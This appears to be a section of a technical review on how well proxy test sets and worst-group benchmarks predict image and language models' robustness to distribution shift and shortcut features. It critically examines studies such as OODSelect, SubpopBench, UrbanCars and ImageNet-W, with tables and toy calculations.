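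| VLCS (photographs) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The X-ray figures come from the full list of results. A plot in the same work shows a correlation of 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the 55,000 images. The correlation is often more negative on smaller subsets, such as −0.97 on 40,000 X-rays and −0.77 on 1,000 Terra Incognita images.

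Salaudeen and colleagues write that outliers don't change their conclusions, but the rank correlation is positive for PACS and for hospital 5. In PACS, the inversion depends on a small subset and a few unusual models. At hospital 5, it depends on the subset's size, since both correlations are negative for a subset of 15,000 images (−0.58 and −0.71).

The weak result for PACS fits the earlier estimate by Ye and colleagues, who found diversity shift but no correlation shift in PACS. However, they also estimated zero correlation shift for Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, where the inverted subsets are larger.

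The main claim is also worded differently across versions of the abstract. In one version, the positive line "is often" an artifact of averaging over different kinds of examples, while in the conference proceedings it "can be" one. "Can be" is the safer wording, given the PACS results.

### How many patients does an inversion affect?

In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages roughly match the sizes of the PACS and X-ray subsets in the table. But a correlation of −0.46 or −0.60 is too weak to imply that the best model on average is the worst on the subset. The statement fits the subset of 40,000 X-rays (56% of the set) much better, because the rank correlation there is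 −0.98.

Even there, the negative correlation describes an average over the subset and doesn't mean that better models do worse on 40,000 individual patients. In the toy table, adding image 1 to images 7 and 8 changes the four accuracies to 100%, 100%, 67% and 33%. The correlation stays at −0.94, although every model gets image 1 right. A large subset, too, can include many X-rays on which the models hardly differ.

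A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the better models lose, which a hospital would need to know to judge the harm. Suppose one model beats another by five points on all 71,433 X-rays but trails it by one point on the subset of 55,000. It must then be about 25 points ahead on the remaining 16,433. So the inversion could be a small loss on most images, which appears because the search removed the images on which better models gain the most.

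### What the subsets have in common

Salaudeen and colleagues used the clinical and demographic records that come with the X-rays to compare the subset with the full set. The share of images with no finding is almost the same, at 39% and 38%. A larger share of patients in the subset have "Pleural Other", a label for certain abnormalities of the lining around the lungs (68% against 61%). The two sets also differ significantly in sex, race and the presence of support devices. The researchers conclude that models which improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and central part of the chest).

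The direction of the pleural difference is easier to trust than the percentages, because an X-ray with no finding should not show a pleural abnormality, yet 39% and 68% add up to more than 100%. The larger share in the subset is indirect evidence that better models do worse on patients with pleural conditions. A more direct test would be to measure each model's accuracy on all such patients and check whether it falls as in-distribution accuracy rises.

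The Terra Incognita subset includes bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The images left out of it look more like the training data, with the animal centered and in daylight. This suggests that daylight, or something that goes with it, may be the shortcut.

They also tried to describe the selected images automatically. One model captioned 200 training images and 200 selected images, another proposed differences between the two sets of captions, and a third scored how well each proposal matched the images. The proposals for PACS included "extreme weather conditions", although its shifted images are sketches. Those for VLCS, whose categories are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers call the results inconsistent. They also compared the selected images with training images rather than with the rest of the shifted set, so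 even an accurate description might apply to the whole shifted set.

Some shared features may have no description. Salaudeen and colleagues mention that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have been unable to see.

### Would a search always find something?

A search over thousands of images can find an inversion in noise. Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 10,000 images with two possible labels. On about half of the images, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy will guess slightly worse. If we keep only those 5,000 images, the correlation between accuracy on them and in-distribution accuracy will be about −0.87. But a new set of guessing models would show a correlation near zero on the same images.

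Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models at random. They use 60% to select the subset, 20% to choose the search settings, and the last 20% to compute the reported correlations. The inversions in the table therefore hold for models not used in the search, which would not happen by chance alone.

A random split can still put closely related models, such as 50-layer and 152-layer versions of the same network, among both the selecting models and the test models. The researchers therefore repeated the test with each architecture family confined to one group, so that ResNets, for example, appeared only among the selecting models or only among the test models. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion. Their example is the X-ray task, where the inversion is strongest, so it is weaker evidence for tasks where the inversion is weaker.

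Other ways of choosing images did not produce the same pattern. A random sample of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full set. Selecting the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, often gave positive correlations, such as 0.52 for ten PACS images. Looking unlike the training data is therefore not enough to make the correlation negative.

The researchers also checked whether separate searches return the same images by running a new search for each subset size and measuring how much the selections overlap. A score of 0 means they overlap as much as random selections would, and 1 means that every smaller subset lies inside the next larger one. All datasets scored above 0. The researchers take this as support for coherence in datasets without clinical records, but it shows only that the search keeps finding the same images, which might have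 nothing in common that a doctor would recognize.

These checks split the models but use the same images throughout. OODSelect weights only the examples it has seen, so it gives no rule for deciding whether a new patient belongs to the subset. To get stronger evidence of a real group, one could find and describe the subset in half of the patients, then test the description on the other half.

### Wrong labels

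Wrong labels can also make better models score worse on a subset, even if those models use no shortcut, and this would hold for new models too. In a task with two classes, a model that is right 80% of the time scores about 20% on images whose labels are reversed, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores about 10%.

Salaudeen and colleagues try to rule this out by testing the most misclassified examples, which should include many wrong labels. They report that correlations on these subsets are near zero and rarely negative. But for the smallest subsets, the correlation is exactly zero in most datasets, probably because every model gets every example wrong, leaving no variation to measure. Among the 2,500 to 10,000 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation is between −0.30 and −0.44, which meets their threshold for an inversion. It is −0.51 for the 500 most misclassified images from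 hospital 5.

An earlier experiment dealt with mislabelled images more directly. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) built CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of 1,000 images from CINIC-10, one of the test sets for which Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect line. They warn that mislabelled images produce a negative correlation, so they first fine-tuned a CLIP model on CIFAR-10 and kept only the CINIC-10 images it classified correctly. They then selected the 100 images per class on which accuracy fell most as ordinary networks improved.

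As networks trained from scratch improved from 60% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 points. Kaplun and colleagues selected the images using one architecture and found the same pattern with another. Better models can therefore do worse on images whose labels match the predictions of another model, CLIP, though the label and CLIP's prediction could both be wrong.

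A correct label may also be only one of several reasonable answers. In one of the paper's examples, a picture labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a soccer ball. Only the more accurate models detect the ball, which makes them less likely to predict the label.

A similar filter would help with the X-rays, where careless mistakes may not be the only problem. The four training collections follow different annotation guidelines, and the test hospital has its own clinical workflow. A better model may have learned the training collections' standard for an abnormality more exactly, so its predictions may differ more often from the labels of a hospital that uses a different standard.

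### No inversion in zero-shot models

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, like CLIP, without training them on any of these datasets. The models' accuracy on the selected subsets rose with their in-distribution accuracy. The weakest correlation was 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for the X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17.

The researchers don't take this as evidence that such models are robust, and they offer two explanations. The models may not have been trained on these datasets, in which case the "in-distribution" images and the subset are both new to them and there is no reason for the line to reverse between the two. Or the models may have been trained on both, since many of the datasets are public.

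Both explanations fit the idea that a subset exposes shortcuts that models learn from a particular training set. A vision-language model may have learned different shortcuts, which this subset was not selected to reveal. The result is also some evidence against wrong labels as the main cause. If they were, better zero-shot models should also have scored lower on the subset. That argument is weaker for X-rays and tissue slides if the models do little better than guessing, because their scores on both sets might then mostly reflect how often they choose each answer.

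Pretraining had a similar effect on CIFAR-10-Neg, where networks pretrained on ImageNet showed a positive correlation. But many models in the OODSelect experiments also started from pretrained weights, so pretraining doesn't always remove an inversion.

### Can a useful correlation be spurious?

By contrast, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, found no falling trends when they fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and compared accuracies on 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets, including pairs from PACS and Terra Incognita. Accuracy on the shifted dataset rose with accuracy on the original in some pairs and showed no clear trend in the others. They advise people who want accuracy on shifted data to maximize in-distribution accuracy, and suspect that trade-offs between the two are uncommon in test sets that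 were not chosen adversarially.

The two sets of results are compatible because OODSelect chooses examples that show the trade-off. Salaudeen and colleagues cite Wenzel and colleagues for the view that a correlation that holds on the whole shifted set is not spurious, but Wenzel and colleagues conclude only that they observed no trade-off.

A feature might raise a model's accuracy by eight points for 80% of a new hospital's patients and lower it by 12 points for the other 20%. Overall accuracy would rise by four points, which is a reason to use the feature if only the average matters, but Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the average hides the patients who are harmed. Real-world training and test data can also share a historical bias, such as the association between occupation and gender, so a model that relies on the bias will appear to work well in a new setting.

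Part of this dispute is about the definition of "spurious". Salaudeen and colleagues define spurious correlations as those that improve in-distribution accuracy and reduce out-of-distribution accuracy. By that definition, the hospital's feature is spurious on the subset but not on the full shifted set. If "spurious" instead means that the feature does not determine the label, its effect on average accuracy is irrelevant to whether it is spurious.

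The practical disagreement is about whether the current mix of patients will last. If the harmed patients grew from 20% to more than 40% of the total, the same feature would lower average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is used to guard against such changes, so for that purpose the correlation isn't safe just because it raises average accuracy today.

### Testing new models on the subsets

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend running their search on any new benchmark and using the large subsets it finds as separate tests. They have released the subsets they found. These are not misspecified in the earlier sense, because they show no strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but that alone does not prove that a shortcut is responsible.

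Accuracy on such a subset is also misleading by itself. In the toy table, model E has the lowest in-distribution accuracy but a perfect score on images 7 and 8. A new method should therefore raise accuracy on the subset without lowering it elsewhere, which is the goal Salaudeen and colleagues set. As with ImageNet-A, the result depends partly on which models were used to select the images.

Repeating the search takes a lot of computation. The researchers train enough models that adding one more changes the full-set correlation by less than 1%, which requires 1,010 models for VLCS and 610 for Camelyon17. They list between 106 and 350 GPU hours for each dataset. Others can reuse the released subsets without repeating the search only if their models are trained on the same data. A hospital with its own training scans would have to train its own collection of models and supply labelled scans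 from the new setting.

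## Experiments in which the groups are known

A researcher who relies on a proxy test set assumes that success on one group shift predicts success on another that nobody has identified. Researchers cannot check this for an attribute without labels. But some datasets have several labelled attributes, and many others have one, so they can check whether results for one known attribute would have predicted the results for another.

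Retraining the same methods on several datasets shows whether the methods that do best on one also do best on the others. But a proxy score describes a particular trained model, so a closer test of the proxy is to take one model that has learned two labelled shortcuts and measure its accuracy separately on the examples where each shortcut predicts the wrong class.

### The same methods on different benchmarks

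Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms and produced SubpopBench, a collection of 12 datasets and the code to run every method on them. It covers four problems: spurious correlations, rare attribute values, rare classes, and groups that appear only in the test data. Retraining a network's last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 points when classes were rare. It did not improve accuracy when attribute values were rare, and lowered it by 0.4 points when groups were missing from training.

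In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined how well spurious correlations benchmarks agree, using 22 methods and eight SubpopBench datasets. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. The correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ was negative, and DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++.

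NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light, which makes 360 groups. With attribute labels, DFR's accuracy on the worst group was 23.7%, compared with 37.6% for ERM and 43.3% for the best method. DFR may have done badly because it retrains the last layer on held-out images, and NICO++ has only about 24 of these per group. When Yang and colleagues hid the attributes, so that methods could balance only the classes, DFR had the highest score on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%). DFR's ranking on NICO++ therefore depends on which labels the methods receive.

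Some of the disagreement may also be noise. Four methods scored exactly 40.0% on NICO++ in all three runs, which suggests that the worst group has very few test images. With ten images, the standard error would be about 15 points, more than most of the differences between methods.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of this kind. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is no weakness to correct. Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. And similar methods should do best on benchmarks that pose similar problems.

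The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. A simple choice would be the strength of the correlation between the attribute and the label, but this ignores whether a model can use the attribute. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were replaced with random noise, the recorded background labels would still correlate with the birds, yet no model could exploit them. Bell and colleagues instead compare two models on the worst test group:

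$$K = \log \frac{P\big(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}, M_{RW}\big)}{P\big(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}, M_{ERM}\big)}.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and labels of that group. $M_{ERM}$ is an ordinary model, and $M_{RW}$ is the same network trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. $K$ is high when the reweighted model assigns much higher probability to the correct labels than the ordinary one does. For a single picture, if the reweighted model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ordinary model gives it 0.2, $K$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A value near zero means discouraging the shortcut makes little difference.

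$K$ changed as intended when the researchers altered the datasets. It rose as they strengthened the correlation and fell as they added noise to the backgrounds. It also rose when they added noise to the birds, which made the background relatively more useful. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) also found that the benefit of correcting for a shortcut depends on the shortcut's strength. On handwritten digits, correction did not help substantially until well over 85% of training images with the cue had the associated label. Results on chest X-rays were more variable.

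The table includes two benchmarks that Bell and colleagues made as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants has photographs from Asia and Europe, and the continent is too hard to recognize to serve as a shortcut. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how much the correlation with other benchmarks falls for each unit of difference in $K$, so a higher value is better.

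| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups under ERM | Spread between methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
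| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. The ImageNetBG result is less informative than it looks, because SubpopBench has no background labels for that dataset and uses the object classes as groups. ERM might do badly on objects with unusual backgrounds without this showing up in the spread.

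The conclusion about MultiNLI is also doubtful. $K$ depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues say that values from an image network and a language network are not comparable. Only two of the benchmarks consist of text, so MultiNLI's figure in the last column must rest mostly on comparisons with image benchmarks. Yang and colleagues also found that reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by only two points, compared with nine for group DRO. A low $K$ could therefore mean that reweighting does little to correct this shortcut. However, Bell and colleagues found almost the same values of $K$ overall when they used group DRO as the comparison model.

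### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend computing $K$ for one's own data, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that does best on that benchmark. They tried this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new problem. They compared it with using one method everywhere, either group DRO, which does best on average over all benchmarks, or ReSample, which does best over the valid ones and draws training examples equally often from each group. The last dataset, Dollar Street, contains household objects from different regions of the world.

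| New problem | Group DRO | ReSample | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% (from CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% (from Citybirds) |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% (from Waterbirds) |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% (from Waterbirds) |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% (from Colored MNIST) |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% (from MetaShift) |
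| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% (from Citybirds) |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% (from NICO++) |

The closest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. But the largest of these wins was 1.1 points, on Waterbirds, whose closest benchmark is a near copy of it, while the loss on MetaShift was 7.7 points. MetaShift's $K$ is 0.62 below that of its closest benchmark, so the recipe may need a closer match than these benchmarks provide. Averaged over the eight datasets, the recipe reaches 71.8%, slightly below ReSample's 72.3%.

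A hospital that hasn't identified the cue couldn't use the recipe, because computing $K$ requires attribute labels on the test data, to find the worst group, and on the training data, to reweight the examples. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this and also found that $K$ became less reliable as they added errors to the labels.

Inferring the labels automatically is difficult too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried a tool that clusters images by the regions a network relied on. The tool worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. They also found that choosing between models was unreliable when validation sets had few minority examples, even with correct labels.

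Which method works can also depend on the shortcut. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, using pictures of four kinds of place, each usually shown with a certain kind of object. In one version, the object paired with recreational places was a golf ball. In the other, it could be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and a network takes longer to learn this more varied shortcut. The pictures were otherwise identical.

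The slower shortcut did less harm under ERM, with a worst-group accuracy of 29.3% against 21.9%. But it lowered JTT's score from 63.5% to 55.8%, and it lowered the score of SPARE, which also infers groups from early training, from 66.3% to 62.2%. SPARE fell from second to seventh place among nine methods, although it had been the best of them on Waterbirds. Methods that infer groups this way rely on the network learning the shortcut first, so success against an easy shortcut is weak evidence that they will work against a slower one. ERM still came last in both versions, so correcting for the shortcut was better than doing nothing in either case.

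### Two shortcuts in one model

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested models that had learned two shortcuts at once. Each picture in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley for a city car or a forest road for a country car, and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and object are independent given the type of car, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of the pictures.

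The researchers reported in-distribution accuracy and how far it drops when one or both cues are misleading. The table lists the accuracies calculated from these figures. CutMix, a common technique, pastes part of one training image into another.

| Training method | Training mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
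| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 95.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| JTT, first model trained for two passes | 94.6% | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |

Suppose a researcher knew nothing about the backgrounds and used pictures with misleading objects as a proxy. Group DRO with object labels would look like a clear success because it gains almost nine points over ERM on this proxy, but it loses 18 points on pictures with misleading backgrounds. CutMix gains about five points on the same proxy but loses 31 on pictures with misleading backgrounds and 18 on pictures where both cues are misleading.

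The cue that JTT mainly corrects depends on how long its first model trains. After one pass through the data, an ERM model's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. The mistakes JTT collects therefore come mainly from reliance on the background at first, and more from reliance on the object later. Without labels for both cues, a researcher wouldn't know which one JTT had corrected.

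### Why correcting one cue can hurt

Li and colleagues describe these results as reducing reliance on one shortcut and amplifying reliance on another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that accuracy can fall in this way even if the model relies on the other shortcut no more than before. In Alavi's simplified linear model, each cue that the classifier uses has a strength $s$, and the classifier is right when

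$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0.$$

The core is the feature that determines the label. If training removes a shortcut, its strength disappears from the sum and the others keep theirs. Suppose the strengths are 3 for the car, 4 for the background and 2 for the object:

| Change to the model | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
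|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| Object cue removed | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| Background cue removed | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength of the car increased by 2 | 3 | 7 | −1 |

A helpful object could make up for a misleading background until training removed the object cue, and the model now gets those pictures wrong. The lowest total still rises, from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this setting. CutMix isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't cleanly remove either cue.

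The table also shows why a gain on a single proxy is ambiguous. On pictures with misleading objects, removing the object cue and strengthening the car cue both raise the total from 5 to 7. On pictures with misleading backgrounds, removing the object cue makes the model fail, while strengthening the car cue makes it more secure. The proxy score therefore doesn't show whether a gain came from better use of the core feature, as people who use proxy test sets hope.

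Alavi found the predicted pattern in real photographs, using a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark as a second shortcut. Randomizing the watermark in training lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8% when training randomized the watermark, to 93.4% when it randomized the background, and to 98.2% when it randomized both.

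A harsher experiment added eight artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs, and removed four of them in training. Accuracy then fell by an average of 42.4 points in groups where only the other four were misleading. Of these 15 groups, 11 did significantly worse and none did better. This is strong evidence against assuming that robustness to some shortcuts extends to the rest, at least for methods that target particular cues. But the network was trained from scratch, and the animal was a weaker cue than the correct cue would be in most real data with shortcuts, so a network with better features might have lost much less accuracy.

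### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but the validation pictures of cartons don't. To test whether models relied on the watermark, they made ImageNet-W by adding a similar transparent watermark to every validation image. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average across a range of models, and from 76.1% to 49.4% for a standard ResNet-50. Accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points on average, since the watermark now indicated the correct class.

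Even CLIP, which wasn't trained separately on ImageNet, became 12 points more accurate on cartons when the watermark was added. The web images used to train one version of CLIP include many watermarked cartons. On the ordinary validation set, where the cartons have no watermark, a ResNet-50 scored 48% on cartons and 76% over all 1,000 classes. That gap is only a hint of the problem, because a low score on one class can have other causes.

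Li and colleagues then compared reliance on watermarks, texture and backgrounds. Training a ResNet-50's last layer on images with altered textures reduced the loss of accuracy on such images from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three images. Many of the other increases they count as amplified shortcuts are also small.

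A larger trade-off appeared in SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. With only its last layer trained on ImageNet, SWAG lost 19.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet-R, while a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet lost 50.4. But when an object's usual background was replaced with one from another class, SWAG lost 10.4 points and the other network lost 5.4. A researcher who used ImageNet-R to measure general robustness would have chosen the model that relied more on backgrounds.

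This wasn't true of every model with more pretraining. When the researchers trained all of SWAG's layers on ImageNet, both drops were smaller than in the ordinary network. Yang and colleagues also found that larger pretraining datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy. Some gains carry over from one shortcut to another, but the ImageNet-R score alone isn't enough to identify them.

### New examples within a known group

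Even when researchers know the worst group and measure its accuracy correctly, the result describes only the kinds of examples they tested. If group $g$ contains subgroups $h$ with shares $r_h$, its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g = \sum_h r_h\,\mathrm{Acc}_{g,h},$$

which changes when the shares change.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests such changes in the smallest groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after the change. All the methods used group labels.

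| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, changed | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Hierarchical method | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE had the highest worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA but lost 34.7 percentage points after the change, or 38% of its original score. On Waterbirds, PDE lost 5.9 points and LISA lost the most, 10.1 points. PDE's average accuracy on CelebA fell only from 92.0% to 91.6%, because blond men make up only about 1% of the data.

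The apparent gains on Waterbirds come from errors in the original labels, which classify three landbird species as waterbirds. After the researchers corrected these labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original groups, so the change to seabirds lowered its score by 2.4 points.

The hierarchical method, which the same researchers designed, prepares the model for such changes during training by moving each example's internal representation slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. It allows larger moves in smaller groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that allowing for uncertainty within groups works better than group DRO under such shifts. But the hierarchical method still lost 18 points on CelebA, so it only partly solves the problem.

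These tests are deliberately severe, because each replaces a group's examples with a kind that the group lacked in training. PDE's result on the changed CelebA also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. If someone had labelled glasses as well as gender, blond men with glasses would have been a separate group, and ordinary worst-group accuracy could have exposed the failure. Without that label, the score for blond men is itself a proxy for accuracy on a smaller, unlabelled group.

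## Whether a gain on one shifted test set appears on others

Experiments with labelled shortcuts cover only known cues. Shifted test sets are easier to obtain, and a researcher who has several can check whether models that do well on one also do well on the others. If gains don't carry over from one test set to another, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to a group nobody has identified.

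In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' gains on one shifted test set appear on others. They first had to account for the fact that as a model learns a task, its accuracy rises on almost every test of that task, so its scores on two shifted test sets tend to rise together even if the shifts have nothing in common.

### Removing what ordinary accuracy explains

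Partial correlation takes out this shared rise. Boglioni and colleagues saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. For each shifted test set $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the score at checkpoint $t$ from the in-distribution score $s_t$. They kept the residual, which is the actual score minus the prediction, and correlated the residuals from two test sets:

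$$e^{d}_t = s^{d}_t - f^{d}(s_t), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}\big(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}\big).$$

The residual resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of one model instead of many models. A made-up run with four checkpoints and two shifted test sets, P and Q, shows what the correction does. The predictions come from straight lines fitted to the four points.

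| Checkpoint | In-distribution | P | P predicted | P residual | Q | Q predicted | Q residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% | 54% | +2 | 49% | 50% | −1 |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 62% | −2 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| 3 | 80% | 68% | 70% | −2 | 75% | 70% | +5 |
| 4 | 90% | 80% | 78% | +2 | 77% | 80% | −3 |

The raw scores on P and Q have a correlation of 0.90 because both rise as the model gets better at the task. The residuals have a correlation of −0.67, which means that when the model does better than expected on one set, it tends to do worse than expected on the other. The raw scores alone would therefore make P seem a better guide to Q than it is.

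### Seven language models, eight test sets

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned four OPT models (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three OLMo2 models (7 to 32 billion) on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, with three runs per setting. They tested the checkpoints on both datasets and six others. Three of these, HANS, PAWS and ANLI, were designed to make models fail. The other three were SciTail (science exam questions), WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) and RTE (general entailment). They left out pairs labelled "neutral", so random guessing scores 50% on every dataset.

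The study found no stable relationship between test sets. The same two sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Averaged over all pairs of test sets, the correlations did not grow with model size and differed little between models trained on MNLI and those trained on SNLI.

The accuracies alone show how much a conclusion can depend on the test set. The table compares the largest model of each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, using the checkpoint with the highest SNLI accuracy from each run.

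| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B gets 86.0% on MNLI but does no better than guessing on PAWS. OPT and OLMo2 are less than two points apart on SNLI, but OPT scores 16 points higher on SciTail and 20 points lower on PAWS, so which model a researcher would prefer depends on which of these test sets they used.

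The partial correlations are harder to interpret than these scores. After training on 128 MNLI examples, all four OPT models scored between 46% and 49% on PAWS and between 49% and 53% on ANLI. At that level, changes between checkpoints may be noise or may reflect how often the model answers "yes", so a correlation computed from them could easily be positive or negative. Neighboring checkpoints also resemble each other, so a run contains less independent evidence than the number of checkpoints suggests. Some of the sign changes could therefore be due to chance. The study gives good reason to doubt that the relationship is dependably positive, but much less reason to believe any particular negative correlation.

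It also covers a single task, and its models are older and much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the pretraining data included the test sets. Most importantly for proxy test sets, checkpoints of one run differ mainly in training time, whereas researchers usually want to compare competing methods.

### Identical training with different results

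Interest in this question goes back to *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. They changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs whose second sentence uses only words from the first but is not entailed by it, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

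D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treated such results as symptoms of a general problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on in-distribution data but may behave very differently on other data. In the usual account of shortcuts, by contrast, models fail because relying on the wrong feature improves their performance on the training data. If that were the whole explanation, identical training should produce the same failure every time.

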